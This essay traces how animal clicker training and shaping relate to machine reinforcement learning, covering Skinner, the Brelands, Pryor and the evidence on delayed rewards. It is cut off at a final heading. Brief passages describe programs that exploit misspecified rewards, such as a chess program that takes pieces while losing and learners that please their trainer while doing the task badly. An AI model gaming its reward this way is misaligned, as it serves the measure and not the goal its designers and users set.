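# From animal clicker training to machine shaping: what carried over into the design of feedback

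## Reinforcement in animals and in machines: the basic terms

In clicker training, the trainer makes a short sound, usually a click, at the moment an animal does something wanted, and then gives it food. Reward-based methods like this one can produce very unlikely behaviour. Jason Goldman, in Scientific American's *What Is Operant Conditioning?*, describes three dogs in New Zealand that learned to sit in the driver's seat of a car, shift into gear and steer. From the 1990s on, researchers in robotics, computer animation and machine learning borrowed the trainers' vocabulary, and some of their methods, to teach robots, virtual animals and learning programs. Some of these links are documented by citations, shared authors or a stated model, while others are only resemblances. Telling them apart requires one set of terms from the psychology of learning and another from reinforcement learning,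 the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. The two sets partly overlap, which causes confusion.

### What psychologists mean by reinforcement

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes with food in view outside. One box opened only after the cat had pressed a platform, clawed at a string and pushed a bar. Sutton and Barto (2018) report in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on reinforcement learning in machines, that escape times almost always fell with practice, for example from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. Thorndike derived the law of effect from such experiments. As he stated it in *Animal intelligence* (1911), a response closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly tied to the situation and more likely to recur in it, while discomfort weakens the tie. He later revised the law, partly because reward and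 punishment turned out to work differently.

B. F. Skinner dropped the appeal to satisfaction and described reinforcement by its effect on how often a behaviour occurs. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), which the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2014) has put online, he describes a hungry pigeon in a box with a food tray. The experimenter sights across the bird's head at a scale on the far wall, picks a line that the head seldom reaches, and opens the tray whenever the head rises above it. The bird immediately begins to raise its head above the line more often. It also begins to reach higher lines, so the experimenter can raise the requirement, and within a minute or two the head seldom drops below the original line. Raising the requirement in this way is a small case of shaping, which means building a new behaviour by reinforcing closer and closer approximations to it. An operant, in Skinner's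 vocabulary, is a class of responses with a common effect, here every movement that carries the head over the line. Operant conditioning is the change in how often that class occurs.

Skinner defined a reinforcer solely by its effect, which is to make a response more frequent. The only way to identify one is to count how often the response occurs, make the event depend on the response, and count again. If a dog sits no more often when sitting earns it a biscuit, the biscuit is not a reinforcer for that dog on that day.

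A trainer can add or remove something pleasant or unpleasant, so there are four kinds of consequences. The examples are Goldman's.

| | Something pleasant | Something unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| **Added** | Positive reinforcement: a child gets candy for playing nicely, and plays nicely more often | Positive punishment: a parent yells at a misbehaving child, who misbehaves less |
| **Removed** | Negative punishment: a parent takes away television, and the child misbehaves less | Negative reinforcement: a parent cuts the week's chores in return for good behaviour, which becomes more frequent |

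"Positive" and "negative" describe whether a stimulus is added or removed, not whether it is pleasant. "Reinforcement" and "punishment" describe whether the behaviour becomes more or less frequent. In 1953, however, Skinner defined punishment by the procedure alone and doubted that it weakened behaviour in any lasting way. Colombo dos Santos and de Carvalho Neto (2019), in *B. F. Skinner's evolving views of punishment*, contrast his view with the functional definition, under which a consequence counts as punishment only if it reduces the behaviour. Several reviewers they cite find that behaviour analysts mostly favour the functional definition.

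Food is a primary reinforcer because it reinforces a hungry animal's behaviour without any earlier learning. A light has no such effect at first, but if food arrives each time it goes on, the light will in time become a conditioned reinforcer (many writers say "secondary") and reinforce behaviour too. According to Skinner, a conditioned reinforcer's power grows with the number of pairings, depends on the food following soon, and fades quickly when the food stops. Trainers usually explain the click in these terms. The pairing can also happen by accident. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues, Chapter 12*, Skinner recalls that he had unwittingly turned the sound of a food dispenser into a reinforcer, after which a single reinforcement was enough to establish lever pressing.

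When reinforcement stops, the behaviour fades, which psychologists call extinction. Extinction is much slower than conditioning, sometimes taking many hours, and the decline can be uneven. A pigeon whose pecks are no longer reinforced turns away from the disk, coos and flaps its wings, then comes back and pecks again. Extinction differs from punishment because the behaviour neither brings anything unpleasant nor causes the loss of anything pleasant. It also differs from forgetting because the animal has to make the response and get nothing for it. Some pigeons that had no chance to earn food by a response for six years, about half a pigeon's normal life, still made the response many times before stopping.

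How long a behaviour persists after reinforcement stops depends on how regularly it was reinforced. A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which responses are reinforced. On a fixed-ratio schedule, every tenth peck, say, brings food; on a variable-ratio schedule, the required number of pecks changes each time, as with a slot machine. On a fixed-interval schedule, the first peck after a set time, such as ten minutes, brings food; on a variable-interval schedule, the time changes. In both cases, earlier pecks bring nothing. Scientific American gives the surprise quiz as an everyday example of a variable-interval schedule that keeps students studying. Skinner found that occasional reinforcement can make behaviour far more resistant to extinction than the same number of reinforcements for consecutive responses. After some intermittent schedules, pigeons made as many as 10,000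 responses before they more or less stopped.

### The machine's terms, in a corridor of five cells

Reinforcement learning starts from a different problem, which is how a program should act to collect as much reward as possible when nobody tells it which actions are right. A small example is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Five cells lie in a row, numbered 1 to 5. The learner starts in cell 1, and a mat lies in cell 5. At each step the learner moves one cell left or right, except that a move left from cell 1 leaves it where it is. Reaching the mat brings a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other step brings a reward of 0.

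The *state* is the learner's situation, here the number of the cell it is in. An *action* is a move. The *reward* is the single number the learner receives after each action. A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin".

The *return* is what the learner has to make as large as possible, namely all the reward still to come, usually with later reward counting for less. With $R_{t+1}$ for the reward that follows the action at time $t$, Sutton and Barto define the discounted return as

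$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1. (Sutton and Barto call it the discount rate, which is confusing because other writers say that a high $\gamma$ means a low rate of discounting.) If $\gamma = 0.9$, a learner that walks straight to the mat and gets rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 has a return from the start of $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. If it wastes two steps on the way, the return falls to $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, because the reward comes later.

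At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and researchers call such a learner *myopic*. In the corridor, a myopic learner has a reason to go right in cell 4 but no reason to prefer any action in cells 1 to 3. Having no discounting ($\gamma = 1$) can also cause problems. One of Sutton and Barto's exercises describes an undiscounted robot that gets +1 for leaving a maze and 0 otherwise, and that shows no improvement however long it trains. Any route that eventually gets out gets a total reward of 1, so the robot has no reason to prefer a short one. Discounting fixes this, and so does a reward of −1 for every step.

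The *value* of a state is the return the learner can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy, and the *value function* assigns each state its value. Under "always go right", with $\gamma = 0.9$, cell 4 has a value of 1, cell 3 has 0.9, cell 2 has 0.81 and cell 1 has 0.73. The mat has a value of 0 because no further reward follows it. Many algorithms instead use *action values*, the expected returns for taking a particular action in a particular state.

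The learner doesn't know these numbers at the start and has to estimate them. The *temporal-difference error* measures how far one estimate disagrees with the next:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

Here $V(S_t)$ is the estimated value of the state the learner has just left, and $R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1})$ is a better-informed estimate of the same value, made one step later. The learner then shifts $V(S_t)$ by some fraction of the error. Suppose the fraction is one half, all the estimates start at 0, and the learner walks right. On the first run the error is 0 until the last step, where it is 1, and the estimate for cell 4 rises to 0.5. On the second run the step from cell 3 to cell 4 brings no reward but produces an error of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, and the estimate for cell 3 rises to about 0.23. Value keeps spreading back from the mat by one cell per run, so cell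 2 gets a value on the third run and cell 1 on the fourth.

Sutton and Barto tested temporal-difference learning on a similar corridor, with five states in a row and an exit at each end. Every move was random, and only the right-hand exit gave a reward. Over 100 repetitions, temporal-difference learning was consistently more accurate than a method that makes adjustments only after each walk ends.

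### What the fields share

A light that has come to predict food plays a similar role to a cell that has come to predict the mat. Sutton and Barto draw this parallel in the temporal-difference error, where they call $R_{t+1}$ the contribution of primary reinforcement and the change in predicted value, $\gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$, the contribution of conditioned reinforcement.

Reinforcement learning in machines partly descends from ideas about animal learning. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system", a machine that tries actions at random, cancels its tentative choices when it receives a pain signal and makes them permanent when it receives a pleasure signal. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a first-hand history, Barto (2019) writes that the modern field began for him in the late 1970s, with a project to assess the physiologist Harry Klopf's idea that single neurons seek pleasure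 and avoid pain, which Barto describes as a version of Thorndike's law inside the neuron. He and his colleagues, who soon included Sutton, searched the earlier literature and were surprised to find that machine-learning researchers had mostly abandoned trial and error while believing that they were studying it. Those researchers' programs received the correct answer and reduced their error relative to it, whereas a reward only evaluates what the learner did, without supplying the correct answer.

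Machine reinforcement learning draws on both psychology and optimal control, the mathematics of finding the best way to steer a system. Value functions came from optimal control, which Richard Bellman and others developed in the 1950s, mostly without any learning in it. Psychologists developed the idea of prediction errors separately. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 model of conditioning used the gap between expected and actual outcomes to drive learning, and Sutton and Barto later generalised it in a temporal-difference model of conditioning.

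Schedules of reinforcement show that machine learning adopted only part of the research on animal learning. Sutton and Barto say they want effective algorithms rather than a replica of animal learning, and they describe the modelling of Skinner's schedule experiments as not well developed. The corridor suggests why this modelling might be hard. If one learner trains with a mat that always gives a reward and another with a mat that gives one half the time, the first learner's estimate for cell 4 will settle at 1 and the second's will hover around 0.5. Once the rewards stop, each arrival halves both estimates, so on average the learner with the unreliable mat always has the weaker expectation. Pigeons show roughly the reverse pattern, in which those rewarded intermittently tend to keep responding longer after rewards stop.

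### Two terms that mislead

Many machine-learning papers use "negative reinforcement" to mean a negative number that makes the preceding action less frequent. In psychology that is punishment, whereas negative reinforcement makes behaviour more frequent. If a buzzer sounds in the corridor until the learner steps on the mat, a psychologist would say that the end of the noise negatively reinforces walking to the mat. If the learner instead loses a point whenever it steps left, that is punishment.

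The term "negative reinforcement" has never been popular, even among psychologists. Macmillan's *Skinner's Experiments*, a textbook chapter, calls it "psychology's most misunderstood concept", and *A Modest Proposal for a Minor Revolution in the Language of Psychology*, published in 1993, proposed replacing the standard definition with one derived from Thorndike. Colombo dos Santos and de Carvalho Neto show that in the 1930s Skinner himself used "negative conditioning" and "negative reinforcement" for a shock that follows a lever press and makes pressing rarer. The engineers' usage matches this one, which Skinner later gave up, but the match looks like coincidence.

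Sutton and Barto warn that what they call a negative reinforcement signal is not Skinner's negative reinforcement. They say they have no critical need for his distinctions, since a single number, positive or negative, covers every case. They also concede that animals seem to have separate systems for attractive and aversive stimuli, with different properties that a single number doesn't capture.

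"Reward" is easy to misunderstand because the word is so familiar. In machine learning, the reward defines the goal. Sutton and Barto's *reward hypothesis* is that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the learner receives. The designer therefore has to reward the outcome they want. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces, for example, may find a way to take them even if it loses the game.

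For a dog trainer, food is only a means of getting the dog to sit. A trainer who can reduce the biscuits to one for every twenty sits and still get a prompt sit has done well, even though the dog would now score worse as a reward maximiser. Skinner's test for a reinforcer doesn't apply to machine reward either. The 1 on the mat is a reward because the designer declared it one, whether or not the learner's behaviour changes. The temporal-difference error is what changes the learner, so Sutton and Barto distinguish the reward signal from the reinforcement signal. Once the estimate for cell 4 has reached 1, arriving at the mat still brings a reward of 1, but the error is 0 and the learner learns nothing from it.

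The two meanings of "reward" conflict when a person supplies the numbers. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied programs that people train by live approval and disapproval. They call all of this feedback reward, even when it is negative. They distinguish the program's learning objective, which is some function of the reward it receives, from the task objective, which the trainer has in mind and the program has no access to. A program can be very good at collecting its trainer's reward and still perform the task badly, as many did in their experiments.

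## Shaping: rewarding closer and closer approximations

A trainer can only reinforce what an animal actually does. Skinner's pigeon already raised its head above the line now and then, but a pigeon left to itself will never bowl, however long the experimenter waits with the food. Shaping gets round this by starting from something the animal already does. (Machine-learning researchers later used "reward shaping" for a different procedure, which adds extra reward to a task's own reward.)

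### A dog learns to spin

In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), Skinner explained to amateurs how to teach a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose, or to lift its head and turn to the right. A trainer can use the same rules to teach a dog to spin in a full clockwise circle.

The trainer starts with a hungry dog, a noisemaker and pieces of food so small that thirty or forty of them hardly dull its appetite. Skinner suggested a "cricket", a small device that makes a high-pitched click. The trainer sounds it, tosses a piece of food, and repeats this every half minute until the dog heads for the feeding spot as soon as it hears the click. At this stage many dogs beg, which interferes with the later training. To prevent this, Skinner advised never clicking while the dog is close to the trainer or facing her.

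Then she watches. The dog shifts its weight, sniffs the floor, looks at the door, and occasionally swings its head slightly to the right. This is far from a spin, but the dog already does it, and it is a movement in the direction she wants. She clicks while the head is still moving, then tosses the food. After several clicks, the dog swings its head right more often.

The dog's swings vary. Sometimes only the nose moves, sometimes the shoulders follow, and occasionally a front paw steps to the side. Once the small swings are frequent, the trainer clicks only if a paw moves. Animals tend to vary what they do when a movement stops earning a reward, as Pryor and Chase (2014) explain in *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior*. Withholding the click therefore lets the small swing fade and also brings out larger ones for the trainer to choose from. She then raises the requirement to a quarter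 of a circle, then a half, then three quarters, then a full circle.

Sooner or later the trainer will ask for too much. Suppose the dog reliably turns a quarter circle and she holds out for a half. After six or seven tries without a click, the dog sits down. If she keeps waiting, she may lose the quarter turn as well. Skinner's advice for the cupboard lesson is to return to the earlier response, so she clicks a few quarter turns and then asks for slightly more. Some laboratories make this a fixed rule. In *The role of visual cortex acetylcholine in learning to discriminate temporally modulated visual stimuli*, a rat that missed the criterion for one stage of training went back to the previous stage.

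Once the dog spins freely, it needs a cue. The trainer says "spin" just before the dog turns, and from then on clicks only the spins that follow the word. Spins at other times go unrewarded and die out. Skinner did something similar with a pigeon and two printed cards. The bird got food for pecking the card marked PECK and a spell of darkness for pecking the one marked DON'T PECK, and it soon appeared to read them.

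Last, she rewards fewer of the spins. She clicks for every second spin, then for every third or fourth on average, in an irregular pattern, because intermittent reinforcement makes behaviour more persistent. Clicker trainers give food after every click, so the food becomes less frequent too.

The consequence of a given movement changes throughout the lesson. A quarter turn that earned food in the third minute earns nothing in the sixth, because the trainer judges it against what the dog can do by then.

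### What the method asks of the trainer

Skinner held that all normal dogs learn about equally easily in this way, and that in harder tasks, such as teaching a pigeon to play a tune, the trainer's skill limits the result as much as the animal's does. He stressed timing most. He wrote that a delay of even one second destroys much of a reinforcement's effect, and he advised against a whistle because the trainer has to draw breath first. Dolphin trainers chose the whistle anyway because it carries both in air and under water. Trainers rely on the click to solve the timing problem, but the few controlled comparisons reviewed in *Function matters* (Dorey and Cox, 2018) mostly found no benefit from adding it.

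The trainer also has to see small differences as they happen. Skinner suggested using a sighting line to judge a dog's head lifts, as with the pigeon's, because the trainer would otherwise reward some low lifts and miss some high ones.

Trainers have to judge how far to raise the requirement and when, and there is less evidence for taking small steps than one might expect. In *Shaping the location of a pigeon's peck*, Eckerman, Hienz and colleagues gave pigeons grain for pecking at particular places in a ten-inch-wide area, then shifted the rewarded place back and forth. Every step size they tried, from half an inch to three inches, moved the pecking, and larger steps moved it further. Rapid steps worked about as well as slow ones. But these birds only had to move a peck sideways. A dog learning to spin has to put together a movement it has never made, so a large step is more likely to leave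 the trainer with nothing to reward.

Skinner also said the trainer must not touch the dog, talk to it, coax it or draw its attention to anything. The click and the food are the only contact allowed. The trainer has to be consistent, because each wrong click strengthens the wrong movement. Skinner's laboratory eventually built equipment to deliver reinforcement, partly because people doing it by hand could lose patience.

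People can also shape behaviour without meaning to. Skinner describes a busy mother who doesn't answer her child's quiet requests and responds only when the child raises its voice. As she gets used to the louder voice, she responds only when the child is louder still. She teaches the child to shout by raising the criterion step by step, as a good trainer would.

### The bowling pigeon and the Dalmatian

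Skinner described shaping by hand before he had done it. In a 1937 scientific exchange, he gave the impression that he had taught rats to press a lever this way. Some forty years later he admitted that he hadn't, but had been sure it would work. Peterson (2001), in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, finds that in every operant experiment Skinner had written about before 1943, the apparatus delivered the consequences.

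That changed during Project Pigeon, a wartime attempt to have pigeons guide missiles by pecking at an image of the target. In *Pigeons in a Pelican* (1960), Skinner recalls working on the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill with Norman Guttman and Keller Breland, a graduate student. The food company General Mills backed the project, hoping the government would take it over. One day in 1943, while they waited for official approval, they tried to teach a pigeon to bowl. According to Karen Pryor's summary, *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping*, Skinner disconnected the automatic feeder's switch and operated the feeder by hand, rewarding the bird first for looking at the ball, then for touching it, then for pecking harder. Very soon the pigeon was knocking the ball all over the box.

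These researchers had been conditioning animals for years, yet Skinner wrote in 1958 that the result "amazed us" (B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11*, 2022). A person at the switch could reward a movement that nobody had planned for and change the requirement from one second to the next, whereas a feeder wired to a lever rewards one fixed response. In the same passage, Skinner says Breland was so impressed by the sight that he gave up a promising career in psychology to train animals commercially.

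Peterson credits *How to Teach Animals* with the first printed use of the term "shaping" and the first printed description of a clicker as a conditioned reinforcer. He also suspects that Skinner had never taught a dog a trick by this method when he wrote the article, though he may have watched Breland and his wife Marian do it. Joseph Roddy, a writer for LOOK magazine, was sceptical, so he brought Skinner a young Dalmatian called Agnes and asked him to make her run up a wall.

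Skinner used the photographer's flash in place of a clicker. He first paired it with small cubes of beef, which also got Agnes used to the light. He then taped horizontal stripes to a wall in the apartment of his student Charles Ferster and set off the flash each time she reached the required height, so the photographs recorded the steps of the training. Within twenty minutes she was running up the wall. Ferster then taught her to open a pedal bin.

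Peterson thinks Skinner was lucky in two ways. Dalmatians are keen jumpers, and the stripes Skinner had put up to guide his own eye probably gave Agnes something to jump at. A modern trainer would teach the dog to touch a target and then move the target up the wall, which Peterson guesses would have taken five or ten minutes. If so, Skinner's rule against helping the animal can slow training, because the trainer has to wait for the right movement instead of prompting it.

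### From feed stores to pet dogs

The Brelands started a business, Animal Behavior Enterprises, that let other people use shaping. The University of Central Arkansas' *Keller Breland* describes the chicken shows they devised in 1946 for the farm-feed division of General Mills. In feed stores across the United States, chickens danced, played the piano and found hidden objects. Feed salesmen, whom the Brelands had taught through manuals and workshops, gave the rewards. In the 1950s the Brelands built coin-operated booths in which an animal performed without a trainer. They also taught dolphin trainers in Florida and, in the early 1960s, staff of the US Navy's marine mammal programme, who had to practise on chickens first.

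The Brelands trained dogs with tin crickets and promoted the method to pet owners in the 1940s and 1950s, but it didn't catch on, according to *Modern Training and Clicker Training for Pet Owners* on the behavioranalysishistory wiki.

Shaping reached pet owners mainly through Karen Pryor. In 1963 her husband, a founding partner of the Sea Life Park oceanarium in Hawaii, asked her to help train dolphins for a show. Whole Dog Journal's *Karen Pryor* explains that new staff at the park received a manual by a psychology student who had trained a dolphin on Skinner's principles. Dorey and Cox name the student as Ron Turner. Pryor published *Don't Shoot the Dog*, a book for the general public, in 1984. In 1992 she and three other trainers presented the clicker at the annual meeting of the Association for Behavior Analysis International, and the method then spread quickly through seminars and the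 internet. Zoos use shaping too. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* lists grizzly bears trained to give blood samples and antelopes trained to walk into crates.

The credit for clicker training is disputed. Slides from the University of Copenhagen (2019) date a clicker-trained budgerigar to 1943 and a field dog to 1945, well before Skinner's article. Gary Wilkes, who ran the early seminars with Pryor, replies in Click and Treat's *Keller Breland and "Instinctive Drift"* that neither of them had heard of Breland in 1992. Wilkes has a stake in the dispute, and his claim is surprising in Pryor's case, because behavioranalysishistory's *Dolphin Training in the 20th Century* records that the Brelands wrote what was perhaps the first operant manual for dolphin trainers in 1955. Still, the Brelands could have been the first to train a dog with a clicker and have had little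 influence on how dog owners learned to do it. Pryor's own approach goes back to Skinner through Turner's manual.

### Rewarding only what is new

The trainers at Sea Life Park wanted to show audiences how training begins, so in each of four daily shows they picked a new behaviour to reward in a rough-toothed dolphin called Malia. One day she produced a new behaviour unprompted, swimming fast, rolling onto her back, raising her tail in the air and coasting across the tank. Over the following weeks she leapt upside down, swam in corkscrews and drew lines in the silt with her back fin.

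Pryor, Haag and O'Reilly tried to reproduce this deliberately, and published the result in 1969. Their dolphin, Hou, was young and had never taken part in an experiment. According to Pryor and Chase, the team set out to reward a new type of movement in each session, and counted any movement outside Hou's normal swimming as new. The trainer blew a short whistle during the movement and then gave Hou a small fish. Another observer watched from above the water and a third through the glass wall of the tank, and a tape recorded their comments along with the whistle.

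Progress was slow at first. When smooth leaps stopped earning fish, Hou settled into a fixed loop of leaping, entering the water upside down, righting herself and swimming in a circle. She did this 25 times in twelve and a half minutes, then stopped and laid her head on the edge of the pool at the trainer's feet. Her behaviour changed abruptly on the sixteenth day of training. She did one kind of flip 44 times, mixed in some older behaviours and added three that nobody had seen her do, including an upside-down tail slap. The team stopped after 32 or 33 sessions (the retelling gives both figures) because her movements had become too complex for the trainers to tell apart and describe.

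The trainers sometimes had to depart from their plan and reward old behaviours to keep Hou working. The experiment also had no comparison animal. Behaviour becomes more variable whenever rewards stop, so some of the sudden burst of new behaviours could be an ordinary effect of this withdrawal, known as extinction. But both dolphins went on producing new behaviours after the experiment, so extinction alone is a weak explanation.

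In a later experiment on budgerigars, Manabe, Staddon and Cleaveland replaced human judgement with a computer that released food only when a call differed sufficiently from up to the last three. The birds responded by altering and recombining their calls, and one met the requirement by pecking the wall. Hill, Weiss and colleagues studied the same kind of novelty on request in killer whales in *Killer whale innovation* (2022).

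In the spin lesson, the trainer knows from the start what the finished movement looks like, but Hou's trainers did not. They rewarded movements that differed from what she had done before, so they stopped rewarding a particular flip once she had repeated it.

### When trained animals drift

By 1961 the Brelands had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes several of the failures that their training in psychology had not prepared them for.

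In one case, the Brelands tried to train a raccoon to drop coins into a metal box. It easily learned to pick up a single coin but had trouble letting go, and rubbed the coin against the inside of the box before releasing it. When the task required two coins, the raccoon spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. This behavior got steadily worse even though it earned no reward, and the Brelands gave up on the exhibit.

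Pigs had a similar task, carrying large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. They began eagerly, but after some weeks or months, pig after pig started dropping the coin on the way, pushing it along the ground with its snout and tossing it in the air. Eventually a pig might need ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and one worked so slowly that it didn't get enough to eat. Making the animals hungrier made the problem worse. At least a fifth of the chickens that had to peck a toy capsule off a slide began dragging capsules into the cage and hammering them on the floor.

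The Brelands used the term *instinctive drift* for the way a trained response drifts towards strong instinctive behaviour that is close to it. Raccoons rub and wash their food, pigs root for theirs, and chickens hammer at seed pods and insects. These behaviours took more effort than the trained ones and delayed the food, so a learner that maximised discounted reward would have skipped them and carried the coin straight to the bank.

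Later research on sign tracking suggests part of the reason. Pryor and Chase note that animals may respond to a signal for food much as they respond to food itself. A raccoon might then wash a coin, and a pig root at one, because the coin had so often come before a meal. If so, the same kind of pairing with food that gives a click its value would also have spoiled the coin trick.

The paper describes cases picked "more or less at random" from many failures, and gives few figures. It doesn't show how often drift occurs, and most of the Brelands' animals evidently performed well enough to support a business. But the cases count strongly against the assumption that a trainer can attach any response to any signal equally easily in any species. Marian Breland Bailey recalled, in CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, that biologists and anthropologists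 welcomed the paper, while many behaviour analysts, at first including Skinner, thought the couple were deserting the field.

The Brelands went on using conditioning, but concluded that a trainer also has to know a species' instincts, evolutionary history and life in the wild. They built one of their best-known exhibits around an instinct. They had wanted a chicken to stand still on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, but more than half of the birds scratched at the floor instead, as chickens do before they eat. So the Brelands added a box that played a four-note tune when the bird pulled a loop, and presented the scratching as a dance.

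## What the click does, and what happens when food comes late

Trainers rely on the click because they often can't deliver food at the moment of the behaviour. Whether it works depends on how much a delay in food harms learning, and on how well a sound can stand in for the food until it arrives.

### What a few seconds cost

*How clicker training works* (Feng, Howell and Bennett, 2016) describes a 1948 experiment in which Grice trained rats to choose between black and white for food. Rats that got the food at once needed a median of 20 trials to learn the task. With a five-second delay, the median rose to 580. For rats that waited five seconds but received an immediate signal that predicted the food, it was 155. The signal eliminated about three quarters of the extra trials caused by the delay, but these rats still needed nearly eight times as many trials as those fed at once.

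Feng and colleagues also cite a 2010 review by Lattal for the finding that even very brief delays slow the learning of new behaviour. *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* (2005) reports the same slowing in rats learning to press a lever. Rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, learned as well as the other rats when the food came at once and fell behind only when it came late.

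Not every early experiment found that delay harmed learning. The Yale psychologist C. Theodore Perin, in *A Quantitative Investigation of the Delay-of-Reinforcement Gradient*, remarked on how widely the results differed. Watson, for example, had found that animals learned to dig through sawdust for food equally well whether or not they had to wait for it. Spence proposed in 1947 that when animals learn despite a delay, conditioned reinforcers in their surroundings are supplying the immediate reinforcement. This might explain the disagreement. For an animal waiting beside a food cup, the cup itself is a signal, so reinforcement may come with very little delay even when the food is late.

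Delay also seems to do more harm while an animal is learning than afterwards. Costa and Boakes (2007), in *Maintenance of responding when reinforcement becomes delayed*, trained rats to press a lever for immediate food and then introduced a delay of 20 seconds. These rats kept pressing, while rats that had the delay from the start pressed at a low rate throughout. If dogs are similar, a late biscuit does less harm once the dog knows the trick than in the first lesson. *Social Coordination Maintained by Progressive Delay of Coordination-Dependent Reinforcement* (2026) finds that delay also affects responses that partners have to coordinate, as does the presence or absence of a signal during the wait.

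### Reinforcer, marker or bridge

Trainers call the click a secondary reinforcer, a marker and a bridge, often interchangeably. Feng and colleagues treat these as separate hypotheses about what the click does, because each predicts a different result.

| Claimed job | How the signal would help | What an experiment should show |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditioned reinforcer** | It has come before food so often that it now works as a reward | After pairing with food, the signal alone can build a new behaviour |
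| **Marker** | It makes the moment stand out in memory, so the animal can connect it with food that comes later | A signal helps without any earlier pairing, even if it follows wrong choices as well as right ones |
| **Bridge** | It fills the gap between the behaviour and the food | A signal that lasts through most of the gap helps more than a short one |

Skinner ran the test for a conditioned reinforcer in the 1930s. He gave four rats 60 pairings of a sound with food, then put a lever into the cage that produced the sound but never any food. The rats pressed quickly at first but nearly stopped within 30 to 50 presses. The sound could start a new behaviour but soon lost its effect without food. Later experiments with rats, pigeons and monkeys gave similar results. Egger and Miller, for instance, let rats press a lever for a tone followed by food, and the rats pressed more if 135 earlier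 pairings had made the tone a predictor of food.

Measurements of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, are consistent with this account. Hollerman and Schultz found that once a signal reliably predicts a reward, dopamine rises at the signal but not when the reward arrives. If the reward doesn't come, dopamine drops below its normal level. The temporal-difference error follows the same pattern, turning negative when an expected reward doesn't come. Feng and colleagues suggest that the drop may be why animals give up so soon when they hear the signal and get nothing.

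Trainers disagree about whether every click needs food. Dog trainers usually say it does, even after a mistaken click, while zoo trainers leave out the food after some clicks. There is little evidence, but in one experiment by Wennmacher with dogs, food after every click worked slightly better than food after every second click.

### Can a signal help without being a reward?

Marking is harder to test, because any signal that precedes food starts to become a conditioned reinforcer as soon as training begins. Lieberman, McIntosh and Thomas avoided this problem in 1979 by giving the same signal after both right and wrong choices. That signal can't reward the right choice more than the wrong one, so any benefit has to come from something else.

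In a University of Stirling thesis, Edgar traces the idea of marking to experiments in which rats in a maze had to learn which way to turn for a delayed reward. They learned to do this when someone picked them up and handled them after the choice. Lieberman and his colleagues proposed that a surprising event makes an animal search its memory for a possible cause, and that this search fixes the choice in memory so the animal can connect it with the food when it comes. In 1983 Thomas and others repeated the test in a T-shaped maze, using a sound, a light or handling after every choice. Again the rats learned in fewer trials than rats that received no signal.

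Dorey and Cox describe a pigeon experiment, published by Cronin in 1980, that tested marking directly against pairing with food. The pigeons pecked one of two keys, and a minute later the trial ended, with food only if they had chosen the correct key. In the critical condition, lights of two colours came on during the wait. After a correct peck, for example, the bird saw green at once and red just before the food. After a wrong peck, it saw red at once and green at the end.

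The pigeons pecked the wrong key more often when the first light was red, the colour that had come just before food. This suggests that red had become a conditioned reinforcer, which strengthens whatever comes just before it, including a mistake. Marking alone would not explain the difference, because green and red would both make the peck stand out. For a trainer, this means that a badly timed click can teach the wrong thing even if the animal never gets food for the mistake.

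Williams compared all three explanations in 1991, using rats and two levers. White noise meant that the left lever was correct, and a light meant that the right one was. Food always came after a delay. One group heard a brief tone after every press, correct or incorrect, to test marking. A second group heard a tone that lasted through the whole delay after every press, to test bridging. A third group heard the tone only after correct presses, and a fourth heard no tone. Only the third group learned faster than the group that heard no tone.

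Williams concluded that the tone helped because it had become a reinforcer. Feng and colleagues are more cautious, because Williams's tone may have been less striking than the handling and lights that worked for Lieberman and Thomas. The tone also hadn't been paired with food before training began, so it can't have been a reinforcer in the earliest trials. Still, Cronin's and Williams's results both favor reinforcement over marking, and marking has had no comparable success in a direct comparison.

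The evidence for bridging comes from a different kind of experiment. Pigeons will start to peck at a light if food regularly follows it, even though pecking has no effect on the food. Kaplan and Hearst found that they start sooner if a sound fills the gap between the light and the food. Rescorla then gave pigeons a short sound and a long one, after pairing both with food equally often. The long sound, which filled more of the gap, produced stronger pecking, but it might simply have been a bigger reward. These experiments also concern the gap between one signal and another, whereas a trainer wants to link the food to something the animal did. And a click lasts only a fraction of a second, so it leaves almost the whole gap empty.

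The word "marker" is also misleading. Dorey and Cox point out that in the laboratory a marker is a novel, unexpected event unconnected with food. The trainer's click is familiar, comes only after correct behaviour, and is followed by food. It "marks" the moment in the everyday sense but meets almost none of the conditions for the laboratory effect. Feng and colleagues conclude that the click most likely works as a conditioned reinforcer. Dorey and Cox reply that the support for this comes from laboratory animals and that nobody had properly shown it in ordinary animal training.

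Dorey and Cox suggest that the click may also be a cue to go and collect the food. A dog that turns towards its trainer as soon as it hears the click gets the food sooner, and has less time to do something else that the food might reinforce by accident. Teaching an animal where its food comes from can greatly speed up later learning. In an experiment with pigeons, birds with 25 trials of practice at eating from the feeder learned to peck a lit key after one trial, while birds without the practice still hadn't learned after 100.

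### Click and food against food alone

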